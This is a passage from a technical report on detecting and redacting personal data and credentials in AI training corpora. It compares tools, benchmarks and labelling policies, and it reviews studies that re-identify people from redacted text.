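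GLiNER2-PII can also return spans inside other spans, which a classifier that gives each token one tag can't do. If a URL contains an access token, software can remove just the access token and keep the rest of the URL for training.

An AI laboratory could add "internal project name" to the list without retraining the model, but the model might not find the names reliably. Zaratiana and colleagues report that it sometimes mistakes product names, organisations and even common nouns for people. Hsu and Berlin (2026) point out in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* that longer category definitions also slow down the whole scan, because popular models of this kind process them again with every input.

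### Prompted language models

The most flexible design is to give a general language model instructions in plain words. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, prompted GPT-4o to list all personal information in a text as exact strings, then searched the text for each string to find its position. The search fails if the model corrects a typo or changes the spacing. Also, if "Raman" appears once as a colleague's name and once as a kind of spectroscopy, the list doesn't show which occurrence the model flagged.

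A prompt can include exceptions that are hard to express as a category, such as "keep the names of people cited as authors of published papers", but a large model then has to process the entire corpus. If another company hosts the model, the unscrubbed text also leaves the organisation. Privacy Filter, by contrast, uses only 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters for each token and can run on a laptop.

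Developers have used prompted models to look for personal information in real training sets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes using a language model to scan the SynPref-40M dataset, which flagged about 28,000 samples, or 0.07%. More than 23,000 of these received one of the two lowest sensitivity scores, and human annotators confirmed none of those as genuine personal information. The annotators' check gives a good idea of the false alarms, but it doesn't show what the model missed in the other 99.93% of samples.

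These designs increasingly overlap. The package page for Presidio (2026), for example, lists detection by language models alongside the older methods.

### Where definitions disagree

Every design needs someone to decide what counts as personal, and ordinary office text is full of borderline cases.

Definitions differ on whether a business phone number counts as a personal identifier. Savkin and colleagues treat Apple's support hotline as harmless. Privacy Filter's definition covers only numbers associated with a private person, while Hsu and Berlin's also covers company numbers, so that each user of the detector can decide later what to do with them. The GDPR states that it does not cover the contact details of a company as such, as quoted in a judgment on Lexploria, a legal research site, but an employee's direct line is different. *Disclosure of information about individuals acting on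 behalf of legal entities* (2025), a notice from Iceland's data protection authority, reports a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that publishing the names and contact details of people who act for an organisation is processing of personal data.

The last four digits of a payment card are an indirect identifier at most, since only 10,000 combinations exist and millions of people have cards. Hsu and Berlin still label "4327" in "My credit card number ends in 4327". They also label a number that fails the arithmetic check for valid cards if the text presents it as a card number, but they do not label a correctly formatted card number if the text presents it as an order number.

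An IP address, which identifies a device on a network, often appears inside a URL. Nemotron-PII, a synthetic dataset that Steier, Manoel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nemotron PII*, labels only the whole URL, while Hsu and Berlin also label the address inside it. The difference doesn't matter if an organisation redacts every URL, but it matters a lot if the organisation keeps URLs because they're useful for training. The address in Hsu and Berlin's example, 192.168.1.100, belongs to a range that many private networks reuse. It might reveal something to an intruder about how a company's network is organised, but it can't identify a person without further records.

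The hardest case for a research corpus is a colleague named as the author of a method, as in "use Raman's schedule from March". The name is personal data under the GDPR, and the court's ruling suggests that this holds even in a professional context. SPY's policy would leave the name in, because that dataset counts only details about the writer of the text. Privacy Filter is meant to mask private people and preserve public information, so whether it should mask the name might depend on whether Raman is a known researcher. If Raman has published the schedule, the name is also a citation, and masking it would lose the reference to the paper.

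Professional annotators also disagree. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes weekly reviews of disagreements over an identifier's type and where its span begins and ends, after which the team revised its guidelines. Some policies don't carry over to training because they depend on a user's question, which a training corpus doesn't have. In *PII-Bench* (2025), for example, a detail may stay if it is necessary for answering the user's question.

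### Relabelling two benchmarks

Datasets with different labelling policies are hard to combine. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten public datasets by mapping more than 80 label names to 48 standard types. This makes the names consistent, but two datasets can both use "phone number" and still differ on whether a support hotline should be labelled as one.

Hsu and Berlin therefore replaced the labels. They wrote a definition for each of 12 categories, covering what belongs in it, how much evidence the text must provide, which characters to include in the span and how to handle borderline cases. They then used GPT-5 Mini to relabel two synthetic benchmarks, AI4Privacy and Nemotron-PII, according to these definitions.

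On AI4Privacy, the written definitions mostly removed labels. In five categories (credit cards, driving licences, passports, Social Security numbers and tax numbers), between 59% and 86% of the texts labelled as containing the identifier had that label only in the original set. One removed label marked "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although nothing in the sentence indicates a passport. To check whether this was typical, Hsu and Berlin searched the texts for words that name the category, such as "passport", in all eight of the dataset's languages. They found such words in 54.2% of the texts labelled positive in both sets, but in only 0.24% of those labelled positive only in the original.

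The two sets of labels mostly agreed on Nemotron-PII, and where they differed, the new labels mainly added positives. For IP addresses, 29% of positives appeared only in the new labels, nearly all of them inside URLs.

The new labels are not always correct. Hsu and Berlin had two other language models judge a sample of the disagreements, and on AI4Privacy these models chose the new label in 68% and 72% of cases. Some of the remaining cases involved a number in the format of a Swiss social security number, which a knowledgeable reader could recognise without any hint. The 12 categories also leave out names, which are probably the most common identifier in an internal corpus and depend heavily on context.

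These differences have a large effect on measured performance. Hsu and Berlin's own detector found 92% of Social Security numbers in AI4Privacy under the new labels and 24% under the original ones, with the same output. To see how this can happen, suppose the original labels mark 100 texts, and the written definition supports only 20 of them. A detector that flags 18 of those 20 and 5 of the other 80 has a recall of 90% under the definition and 23% under the original labels.

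Recall figures and rankings of detectors therefore depend on the labelling policy. Hsu and Berlin's model had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the labels that match its training, but in 9 under the original labels. OpenAI also adjusted a benchmark's labels when it tested Privacy Filter. It excluded about 10,000 spans that Privacy Filter had flagged and a reviewing model had classified as missing from the labels, which raised F1 from 0.960 to 0.974. OpenAI did not make a similar correction for labelled spans that Privacy Filter did not flag, because the reviewing model's classifications matched human ones for only 85% of those.

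Precision also depends on which identifiers an organisation wants to remove. On SPY's legal questions, Presidio's precision for names was only 17.9%, but many of its "false alarms" were real names of people other than the writer. An organisation that wants to remove all names would count these as correct detections.

### Fitting a detector to a local definition

OpenAI describes Privacy Filter's label policy as static. A user can adjust how readily the model flags text, but can't tell it at run time to ignore support hotlines or flag project names. Changing the policy requires fine-tuning the model on examples labelled under the new policy.

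The defaults may not suit office text. In the sample email OpenAI published when it released the model, the masked version replaces a product's launch date with "[PRIVATE_DATE]" and a project file number with "[ACCOUNT_NUMBER]". The launch date doesn't identify a private person, and a model trained on the masked text would miss a detail about the project.

SPY provides a test of how well fine-tuning can change the policy. It contains 8,688 synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, and its rule that only the writer's details count differs sharply from Privacy Filter's. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on different shares of the training data and measured the results by token:

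| Share of training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 79.5% | 0.545 |
| 1% | 88.8% | 87.1% | 0.879 |
| 10% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 0.962 |
| 50% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 0.983 |

Ten per cent is fewer than 870 texts, which a small team could label in a few weeks. Most of the early gain was in precision, which would fit the model learning not to flag other people's details. OpenAI similarly tuned a version for its own use to separate private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence.

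The SPY result probably overstates how easy this would be on real documents. Savkin and colleagues used one language model, Llama-3-70B, to write all the texts. They filled in the writer's details with Faker, a program that generates fake names and numbers, and then had Llama add the details that weren't about the writer. A detector could therefore do well partly by learning to tell Faker's strings from Llama's, without working out whom a sentence is about, but real chat logs don't contain that difference.

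Fine-tuning worked much less well in another experiment on the same data. Uppala fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, on 3,592 examples from SPY's medical texts, and its F1 was only 0.477. Uppala made three training passes, whereas OpenAI's best result with 10% of the data came after 39, which may explain part of the gap. On a different synthetic dataset, XLM-RoBERTa began to outperform the untuned Privacy Filter at about 500 labelled examples.

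The evidence still supports fine-tuning a detector to fit an organisation's own definition, once someone has written that definition and labelled examples under it. An AI laboratory's examples should come from its own chat and experiment logs, which are very different from medical consultations. If the laboratory later decides to keep the names of published authors, it will have to relabel the affected examples and fine-tune Privacy Filter again.

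## How much sensitive text the detectors miss

Published recall figures for personal-data detectors range from under 10% to nearly 100%, sometimes for the same tool. In one 2026 test, Presidio found 97% of the documents that contained a US Social Security number, but in another it found 7% of the most sensitive details. Both figures can be accurate, because the tests used different texts, covered different types of detail and counted success differently. An organisation has to check how each figure was measured before using it to estimate what its own scrubbing will miss.

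### A test on real documents

Most benchmarks use synthetic text because real personal data is hard to share. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) is an exception that audits real documents. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and researchers use it to test document classifiers. The collection is older than any AI laboratory's files, but many of its pages are letters, memos, budgets and forms that companies wrote for internal use. Human reviewers found sensitive personal data in 15,956 documents (4%), mostly in ordinary paperwork such as CVs, invoices and employment forms.

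Larson and Leach ran four tools on 1,773 of the annotated documents, after a text-recognition program had converted the scans. Presidio, a free tool that relies heavily on rules, detected a Social Security number in 97% of the documents that had one. The three commercial services did worse, with Google DLP at 93%, Amazon Comprehend at 77%, and Microsoft Azure's language service at 70%. Rules work well for Social Security numbers, which have nine digits in a fixed arrangement and usually a label nearby.

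Page layout caused many of the misses. A detector that looks for "SSN" close to a nine-digit number misses the number when the label is a column heading far above it, or when there is no label, as in a biographical sketch that gives the number in brackets after the person's name. Internal corpora are full of tables, and a program that flattens a spreadsheet into text can also separate every value from its heading. Presidio can use the heading only if the scrubbing software passes it with the value.

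These results cover only recall. A tool that flagged every nine-digit number would also have scored well, even though it would have flagged many harmless numbers in an experiment log. Counting by document can also hide misses, because a tool may find one sensitive number in a document and overlook another.

### Details that no tool looks for

The audit found a larger gap in what the tools cover. The annotators recorded eleven types of sensitive detail, but only Social Security numbers and ages had detectors in all four tools. Google DLP also had detectors for sex or gender and for dates of birth, which it found in 82% of the relevant documents. None of the tools detected the other seven types: place of birth, marital or parental status, home address, home telephone number, citizenship, religion and health.

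Two of those seven types are less serious because the tools can find addresses and telephone numbers, but can't tell a home from an office. An organisation could remove the private ones by removing all of them. The other five types would stay in the text unless someone built a new detector, and they aren't rare. RVL-CDIP has 6,125 places of birth and 4,228 marital or parental statuses, compared with 2,342 Social Security numbers.

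In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in synthetic text. They had a language model write 13,427 records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal detail, and sorted the details into three tiers of sensitivity. The top tier includes religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, health, criminal history and date of birth. They then tested five detectors on 1,000 of the records. Presidio found 7% of the top-tier details, a general GLiNER model 42% and Privacy Filter 57%. Two prompted language models found the most, GPT-4.1 with 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 77%.

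The 7% probably reflects Presidio's coverage more than its accuracy. In the RVL-CDIP comparison, Presidio had no detector for religion, health or dates of birth, so it couldn't find them. Prompted models have an advantage here because the prompt can list the types of detail to look for. Vats and colleagues note that much of Privacy Filter's 57% came from its broad label for account numbers, while details such as religion remained difficult to detect.

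The language models' high scores may not carry over to office chat. Generated records often state a sensitive fact outright, as in "Religion: Catholic", and the researchers warn that this may have made the top tier easy. A colleague is more likely to write something like "she's back after her last round of chemo", which names no diagnosis. The tiers are also uncertain. Two annotators agreed on the tier for 90.5% of a sample, but their kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.25.

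### Messy text, fragments and disguised forms

People rarely write chat messages as neatly as benchmark sentences. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) measured how much this affects detection by filling templates with invented personal details. They made 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones that had missing punctuation, slang, abbreviations, typos or a mixture of languages. They compared Presidio with spaCy, the language-processing library that supplies Presidio's default name recogniser, and with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model prompted to list the details.

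| Tool | Recall, tidy text | Recall, messy text |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 85.3% | 70.6% |
| Presidio | 89.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 91.7% | 78.7% |

These figures are generous because the researchers scored each tool only on the types it fully supports, and counted a detected span as correct if it had the right type and even partly overlapped the true span.

Presidio's rules worked very well on numbers with a rigid format, finding every Social Security number and every IP address in both sets, while Qwen's recall on messy text fell to 92% and 86%, respectively. The rules failed when people changed the format, missing email addresses written out in words, such as "eugenewalker at example dot com", and some phone numbers with an extension. Qwen found every phone number but missed 22% of the names in messy text, compared with 5% for the other two tools.

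Software that redacts everything Qwen flags would still remove some of the text counted as missed. Qwen's recall for credit cards dropped from 100% to 54%, largely because it labelled card numbers as Social Security numbers, and its recall for locations halved because it included the city in a longer address span. Zafar and Nowaczyk treat the missing 21.3% as undetected personal data, which overstates how much the software would leave behind.

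Other failures would leave all of a document's sensitive text in place. Qwen's answer was unreadable for 14 of the 560 messy examples, and it returned an empty list for one very informal message that contained a name and an email address. A program can detect an unreadable answer and try again. A mistaken empty list is harder to detect because an empty list is also the correct answer for a document with nothing sensitive in it.

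Privacy Filter has similar weaknesses, according to OpenAI's own stress tests. Its recall for phone numbers was 91.9% when a short phrase introduced the number, but 31.8% when the number stood alone. For dates, recall fell from 89.4% to 22.0%. Recall for names and email addresses depended much less on such a phrase, and was 88.5% and 96.2% when they stood alone. For disguised text, recall was 98% for addresses written with "[dot]", but 67% when the writer spelled out digits as words and 63% when extra spaces broke up the text.

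Detectors also often miss partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Vats and colleagues labelled each detail as complete, partial or obfuscated. Presidio found 23% of complete mentions but only 2% of partial ones, while GPT-4.1 found 78% of partial mentions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. This matters for internal chat, where colleagues often use initials and nicknames.

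Presidio's 7% recall for obfuscated mentions is harder to interpret because the group includes masks such as "[NAME]" and "REDACTED", which expose nobody if missed. It also includes names garbled by scanning errors, which a reader might still recognise.

### Unusual names and other languages

Detectors tend to miss names that are unlike those in their training data. *Mind the Gap* filled its templates with city names invented by a program, and the tools almost never recognised places like "Kellieborough". SpaCy and Presidio often labelled "South Melissaside" as a person. No real city has these names, so the test understates how well the tools work on ordinary addresses. But an organisation's buildings, servers and projects often have invented names too, and those won't be in a general model's training data either.

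Privacy Filter detects email addresses more reliably than personal names, which vary more. Uppala measured its F1 for email addresses at about 0.97 on both AI4Privacy and a set of customer-support messages, but its F1 for names was 0.78 on AI4Privacy and 0.39 on the support messages. In English financial documents, the model's overall recall was 49%. It detected formatted identifiers such as account numbers well but missed details in running text, such as a person's employer or the benefits they received.

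Detection rates also vary widely by language. Hsu and Berlin tested their detector on credit card, Social Security and tax numbers that both the old and new labels marked as sensitive. It found all of them in English and Dutch, but about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. An NVIDIA model from the GLiNER family found 66% in English and 41% in Hindi.

Uppala's results for people's names in encyclopaedic text were far lower. Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. OpenAI designed the model not to flag public figures, which may explain the low English score but not the gap between languages. Uppala checked whether the gap arose because the tokenizer splits words in some scripts into more pieces. Bengali words were split into more pieces than Persian or Ukrainian ones, yet the F1 for Bengali was higher, at 0.20. A more likely cause is a shortage of training examples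 in some languages. A laboratory with staff in several countries should therefore measure recall separately for each language in its corpus.

### One tool, six results

The results for Presidio show how much depends on the test:

| Test | Text | What counted as a find | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larson and Leach, Social Security numbers | Real scanned pages | Detection in the right document | 97% |
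| Zafar and Nowaczyk, tidy set | Synthetic English | Right type, any overlap | 89% |
| Zafar and Nowaczyk, messy set | Synthetic English | Right type, any overlap | 78% |
| Vats and colleagues, complete mentions | Synthetic, 25 languages | Right type, any overlap | 23% |
| Jha, all types | Ten merged English datasets | Right type, exact boundaries | 13% |
| Vats and colleagues, top tier | Synthetic, 25 languages | Right type, any overlap | 7% |

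Jha's low figure comes from PIIBench, the merged benchmark discussed in the previous section. Jha tested eight systems on 1,398 records containing 3,383 labelled items. Presidio had the best F1, at 0.139, which would mean current tools are almost useless if taken literally.

Much of the problem is in how the benchmark labels text. Of the 3,383 items, 873 are financial terms from company filings, such as revenue and assets, which don't identify anyone. The label for people also covers height and eye colour, so a detector that finds every name would still miss some items with that label. Presidio scored zero on IP addresses, the type on which it had a perfect score in *Mind the Gap*.

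The scoring procedure may also be at fault. One of the eight systems was trained on the dataset that supplied the financial terms, yet its overall recall of 2.1% means that it found at most 72 of those 873 items. Such a poor result on familiar material suggests that some correct detections were lost when Jha converted each system's output to the benchmark's labels. PIIBench shows that a tool's categories may not match what an organisation wants to find, but its scores are a poor estimate of how much sensitive text would leak.

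Exact matching lowers scores further. If a detector marks only "Priya" in "Priya Raman restarted run 14", the name counts as found under partial matching, although the surname stays in the text. Marking "Priya Raman restarted" removes the whole name but counts as a miss under exact matching. In the test by Vats and colleagues, Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.51 with partial matching and 0.17 with exact matching, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 0.64 to 0.60. Their labels also treat a full name, the first name and the surname as three separate items, so a detector that marks the full name once can get credit for only one of the three, even though it removed the whole name.

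The most useful measure of scrubbing would be how much of each identifier remains after redaction. Token recall comes closest, although long identifiers weigh most heavily in it. Privacy Filter's token recall was 98.0% on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic dataset.

The same model can get quite different scores on the same benchmark. Zaratiana and colleagues compared five detectors on 100 legal and 100 medical texts from SPY. They counted a detection only if it had the right type and exact boundaries. Their own GLiNER2-PII had the highest recall, at 72% on the legal texts and 68% on the medical ones. Privacy Filter had 64% and 67%, and three other models of the GLiNER family had between 31% and 43%. Uppala, using larger samples of SPY, measured Privacy Filter's recall at 81% and 82%. Uppala also required exact boundaries but doesn't mention requiring the right type, which may account for part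 of the difference.

High recall on SPY came with many false alarms. About 35% of the spans GLiNER2-PII flagged were correct, as were 25% to 27% of those Privacy Filter flagged. The model with the best precision, around 50%, found only 31% of the identifiers. Some of the false alarms were other people's details, which SPY doesn't label. Still, a recall figure is hard to judge without knowing how many false alarms the tester allowed.

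Hsu and Berlin set each detector's threshold so that, for any one category, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At that setting, NVIDIA's model found 98% of the Social Security numbers in Nemotron-PII but 49% of those in AI4Privacy. NVIDIA had trained the model on other examples from Nemotron-PII, so the 98% partly reflects the model's familiarity with that dataset. An organisation that scrubs a corpus can usually tolerate more false alarms than a service that screens live messages, so it could lower the threshold to catch more sensitive text.

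### From recall to documents left in the corpus

The calculations from here on are illustrations with invented corpora. Suppose a laboratory has a million documents, and 20,000 of them contain one credential each. If a scanner has a recall of 88%, it leaves

20,000 × (1 − 0.88) = 2,400

documents with a credential in them. If its recall is 96.5%, it leaves 700. These are the figures for Gitleaks and Privacy Filter from the section on credentials, which can't be compared directly. The example shows only that a recall most people would call excellent can leave hundreds of credentials, any one of which might open an important system.

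Documents with many identifiers are harder to clean completely. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) describes a recall of about 95% as a practical benchmark for removing direct identifiers from clinical notes. If a detector has an independent 95% chance of finding each identifier, it will miss at least one in about 40% of documents that contain ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real misses tend to cluster, because a detector that fails on an unusual surname may fail every time the name appears, so the missed identifiers would be concentrated in fewer documents, with more left in each.

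### Running two detectors together

Zafar and Nowaczyk propose using rules, a name recogniser and a language model in parallel and merging what they flag, but they did not measure how well the combination works.

Calculating two scanners' combined recall from their separate recall figures requires an assumption about how their misses overlap. On SecretBench, Gitleaks has a recall of 88% for distinct credentials and TruffleHog has 52%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.12 × 0.48 = 0.058 of the credentials, and their combined recall is about 94%. About 1,150 of the 20,000 documents would then still hold a credential.

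The calculation fails if the same credentials are hard for both scanners. Let r be the first scanner's recall and q the share of its misses that the second one catches. The combined recall is then

R = r + (1 − r) × q.

If the two scanners' misses are independent, q equals the second scanner's overall recall, 0.52. If the second scanner catches only 20% of what the first missed, R = 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.904, which leaves 1,920 documents. Combined recall could be as low as 88%, if the second scanner catches nothing the first missed. It could also be as high as 100%, because the second scanner finds 52% of credentials and the first misses only 12%. We can't tell from the separate recall figures which of these is true.

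Two tools can miss much the same text. In *Mind the Gap*, spaCy and Presidio had identical recall for names and for locations, in both the tidy and the messy text. Presidio was using spaCy's model to find them, so running both would add nothing for those types. Tools that work in different ways should do better together. To measure q, an organisation can collect credentials the first scanner is known to have missed and count how many the second one finds.

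### What a clean sample can show

An organisation can check its scrubbing by having people read a random sample of the scrubbed documents. Suppose they read 3,000 and find no remaining credentials. If a share p of all documents still had one, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean documents would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

This chance is 5% when p is about 0.001, so at 95% confidence the result is compatible with up to about 1,000 affected documents per million. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", gives the same limit by dividing three by the sample size.

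The sample of 3,000 documents would very probably include at least one miss by the weaker scanner in the earlier example. If 2,400 documents per million are affected, the chance of seeing none in the sample is less than 0.1%. At 700 per million, it is about 12%. To bring the limit down to 100 per million, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 documents without finding a miss.

These limits assume that the reviewers overlook nothing. If they notice only 80% of the credentials in the sample, the limit for a clean sample of 3,000 rises to about 1,250 per million. The sample also has to be drawn at random from the whole corpus. If the detectors' misses are concentrated in the transcripts of one team's AI agents, a sample drawn mostly from design documents will include few of them.

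Recall is hard to estimate from a random sample because few documents contain credentials. A random sample of 3,000 unscrubbed documents from this corpus would include only about 60 with a credential. If the scanner found 58 of those, its measured recall would be 96.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 88.5% to 99.6%. Across the 20,000 documents in the corpus that contain a credential, the scanner could therefore miss anywhere from fewer than 100 to about 2,300. Reviewers can narrow this range by sampling more heavily from places where credentials are common, such as configuration files and command output, and then weighting the results to match the corpus.

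## What redacted text still reveals and what redaction costs

After a detector marks the spans to redact, the choice of what replaces them affects both what a reader can work out from the text and what a model can learn from it. Even if the detector found every name, the remaining words could still identify a person. A model trained on redacted text may also miss facts it needs or learn to write placeholders in its own output.

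### Five forms of redaction

Suppose a detector has flagged the name and the two percentages in the invented research note about training run 14. An organisation could redact them in at least five ways:

| Form | The name | The percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Priya Raman restarted run 14 | Raising the code share from 12% to 19% fixed the spike |
| Blank mask | [redacted] restarted run 14 | Raising the code share from [redacted] to [redacted] fixed the spike |
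| Type label | [NAME] restarted run 14 | Raising the code share from [PERCENT] to [PERCENT] fixed the spike |
| Consistent pseudonym | [PERSON_12] restarted run 14 | Raising the code share from [VALUE_5] to [VALUE_8] fixed the spike |
| Realistic substitute | Elena Novak restarted run 14 | Raising the code share from 9% to 26% fixed the spike |
| Rewritten sentence | A colleague resumed a training run | Changing the data mixture fixed the instability |

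A blank mask reveals the least about the text it replaces, since every name, number and key gets the same mark. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) used it for that reason in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* and accepted some loss of usefulness. But a reader can still tell from the surrounding words that one blank in the note was a person and another was a credential.

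A type label keeps the sentence readable, but it gives every person the same name. If the note continued "Raman told Okafor that her fix had worked", the labelled version would be "[NAME] told [NAME] that her fix had worked", and the model couldn't learn whose fix it was. *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (Pal, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of loss with puzzles in which people repeatedly swap objects and the solver has to say who ends up with what. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved all the original seven-object puzzles but only 4.8% of the redacted ones. When the researchers left the names in and masked only places, organisations and dates, it solved 93%.

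Consistent pseudonyms avoid this confusion by giving each person a separate label and using it everywhere. Software can keep a table of names and labels, or it can compute the labels with a hash function, which turns each name into a fixed string that nobody can directly reverse. The software has to add a secret value, called a salt, to each name before hashing it. Otherwise anyone with the staff directory could hash every name in it and compare the results with the labels.

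Using the same pseudonym for a person in every document also lets an attacker collect everything the corpus contains about that person. Suppose the documents show that [PERSON_12] restarted run 14, was ill in May and is the only Finnish speaker on the data team. A colleague who knows who speaks Finnish then learns who was ill. An organisation can reduce this risk by assigning new pseudonyms in each document, but then the model can't connect events involving the same person across documents.

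Realistic substitutes keep the text looking normal. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) compared them with bracketed type labels on 1,123 chatbot queries, using BERTScore. This measure uses a language model's internal representations to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. Queries with substitutes scored 94.85% against the originals, and queries with labels scored 81.59%. The measure probably favours substitutes, because one name resembles another more than it resembles a label. In a trial with 100 queries, a language model instructed to recover the original values recovered 1.53% of those replaced by labels and none of those replaced by substitutes.

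Substitutes can also hide a detector's misses. If "Priya Raman" survives in a corpus full of invented names, a reader can't easily tell that it is real. But the model learns things that aren't true. A false name for a colleague does little harm, but the substitute in the table would teach the model that raising the code share from 9% to 26% fixed an unstable run, though nobody has tried this.

Rewriting can remove clues that aren't names or numbers, for example by turning "the only Finnish speaker on the data team" into "a colleague". In the research note, it also removes most of the technique, since a model trained on the rewritten note learns that changing the data mixture can fix instability but not which change to make. However, a language model has to process the whole corpus, and it may change facts and will keep any clue it fails to detect.

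### Identifying the subject of a redacted text

Someone who already knows a little about a person can often find that person's record in a redacted collection. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, each with a patient profile, and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

A language model first split each record into single facts. The simulated attacker received three of these facts, chosen at random and reworded, as if they had come from an acquaintance or a social media post. A search program then looked for the redacted record that best matched them. A language model compared the retrieved record with the original, fact by fact, to measure how much of the original information the attacker could infer.

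The researchers also had a model answer the exam questions using the redacted profiles, which shows how much useful content each method left. The results for MedQA were:

| Treatment of the profile | Correct record found | Information inferable | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Azure's tool for personal identifiers | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4o removes details, then paraphrases | 70% | 67% | 67% |
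| Detector finds disclosures and makes them vaguer | 55% | 45% | 62% |
| GPT-4o guesses attributes and removes the clues, three times | 54% | 47% | 62% |
| Whole profile deleted | – | – | 44% |

After Azure's tool replaced the identifiers it found with asterisks, an attacker could still infer 74% of the information in the records, only 11 percentage points less than from the untouched text. The attacker's three facts account for some of this, since they would reveal about 20% of a record without any access to the collection.

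Azure's tool did so little because it isn't designed to remove symptoms, habits and test results, which make up most of a patient profile. Unusual details were especially useful to the attacker. The search found the correct Azure-redacted record 82% of the time when it used the last three facts in a profile, which are often details like laboratory results, and 62% of the time when it used the first three, which often give age, sex and main complaint.

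The two strongest methods in the table still let the attacker find the correct record more than half the time. They also lowered exam accuracy by seven points, which is over a quarter of the accuracy the profile adds. Only generating new profiles with a model trained under differential privacy blocked most of the leakage. This training adds noise so that no single record can influence the result much. This approach reduced the inferable information to about 10%, but exam accuracy fell to 42%, slightly worse than with no profile.

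The attack assumes that the person's record is in the collection and that the attacker knows three facts from it. Outsiders may struggle to meet these conditions with an internal corpus, but coworkers can meet them easily. A model trained only on redacted records could repeat the same revealing facts, but Xin and colleagues tested only the records themselves, so their study doesn't show how often it would.

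Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, tried to restore the masked words themselves. For each mask, a search program retrieved passages from a set of background documents, and a language model used them to propose the missing text. The researchers repeated this until they had filled every mask. They tested Wikipedia biographies, rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and synthetic clinical notes, and they varied what the attacker could search. The table shows how often the smaller of their two models restored a span exactly:

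| What the attacker could search | Biographies | Court rulings | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 1% | 18% |
| General background documents | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| Also the originals of other documents in the set | 10% | 14% | 42% |
| Also the original of the redacted document | 80% | 66% | 91% |

According to the paper's summary, the method can recover up to 80% of spans, but only when the attacker already has the unredacted document. Under the other conditions, the model restored at most 10% of the spans in biographies. In the court rulings, which people had redacted by hand, it restored about 12% to 15% of indirect identifiers and under 1% of direct identifiers when it had background documents but not the original.

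In an internal corpus, an attacker may be able to read the original text of a masked document in another copy that the scrubber handled badly. For example, if the software masks a name in one email but misses it where a reply quotes that email, anyone who reads both can recover the name. Related documents can also help, as the clinical notes show. Most patients had several notes, and access to the other notes more than doubled the share of spans restored. Several tickets about one system failure could have the same effect.

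Charpentier and Lison also tested whether a program could pick the right person from a list of candidates. For the court rulings, the list had 127 names, and the correct one was among the program's first ten choices for 28% of rulings with the masks still in place, compared with about 8% by chance. Filling in the masks without the original document raised this only to between 29% and 37%. For the clinical notes, which concerned 85 invented patients, the program succeeded 57% of the time with the masks in place. The notes were computer-generated in a way that may have made them easier to tell apart, and the language models may have already seen the court rulings, which are public. The results are still relevant to a laboratory's internal documents, because its staff directory is also a fairly short list of candidates.

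This study also attacked documents, not a model trained on them. Its lower figures roughly indicate how much anyone, including a model trained only on redacted text, could guess from context. Such a model would guess better wherever the scrubber had missed another copy of the redacted detail.

### Privacy that depends on context

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that no list of spans can capture what is private, because privacy depends on who tells what to whom. In their example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks about custody of the children and later tells Charlie the news.

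Deleting Alice's messages about her divorce leaves the secret in Bob's replies, and deleting their whole conversation leaves it in Bob's separate chat with Charlie. Anyone who knows the situation can infer the divorce from the custody question, even though the question doesn't mention it. A later message describing Alice as single would also reveal it. A scrubber would have to recognise that all of these messages are about the same secret, although nothing in their wording connects them.

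Brown and colleagues also argue that information can stay sensitive no matter how many people share it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before they published anything, and the material was sensitive the whole time. Similarly, a laboratory may want to keep an unreleased project from outsiders even if hundreds of its employees mention it in chat every day.

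Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text its authors meant for the public. This would rule out training any publicly available model on internal documents. They accept, however, that scrubbing works for well-defined strings whose sensitivity doesn't depend on context, such as a phone number in a standard format.

They wrote that software could not understand context well enough to connect custody with divorce, but current language models do this easily. Their stronger point is that the relevant context may not be in the text. If Alice told Bob in person that the news was confidential, even a careful human reviewer could not learn that from the messages.

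The argument also depends on who will use the model. If only the data team can query a model trained on its own notes, the model doesn't expose them to anyone new. But a company-wide model trained on a private conversation between an employee and a manager would expose it to other employees, even if outsiders could never use the model.

### A model trained on the unredacted text

Another danger arises when an organisation has trained a model on the original text and an attacker obtains a redacted copy. The model may have memorised the missing words, and the redacted copy shows the attacker where they belong.

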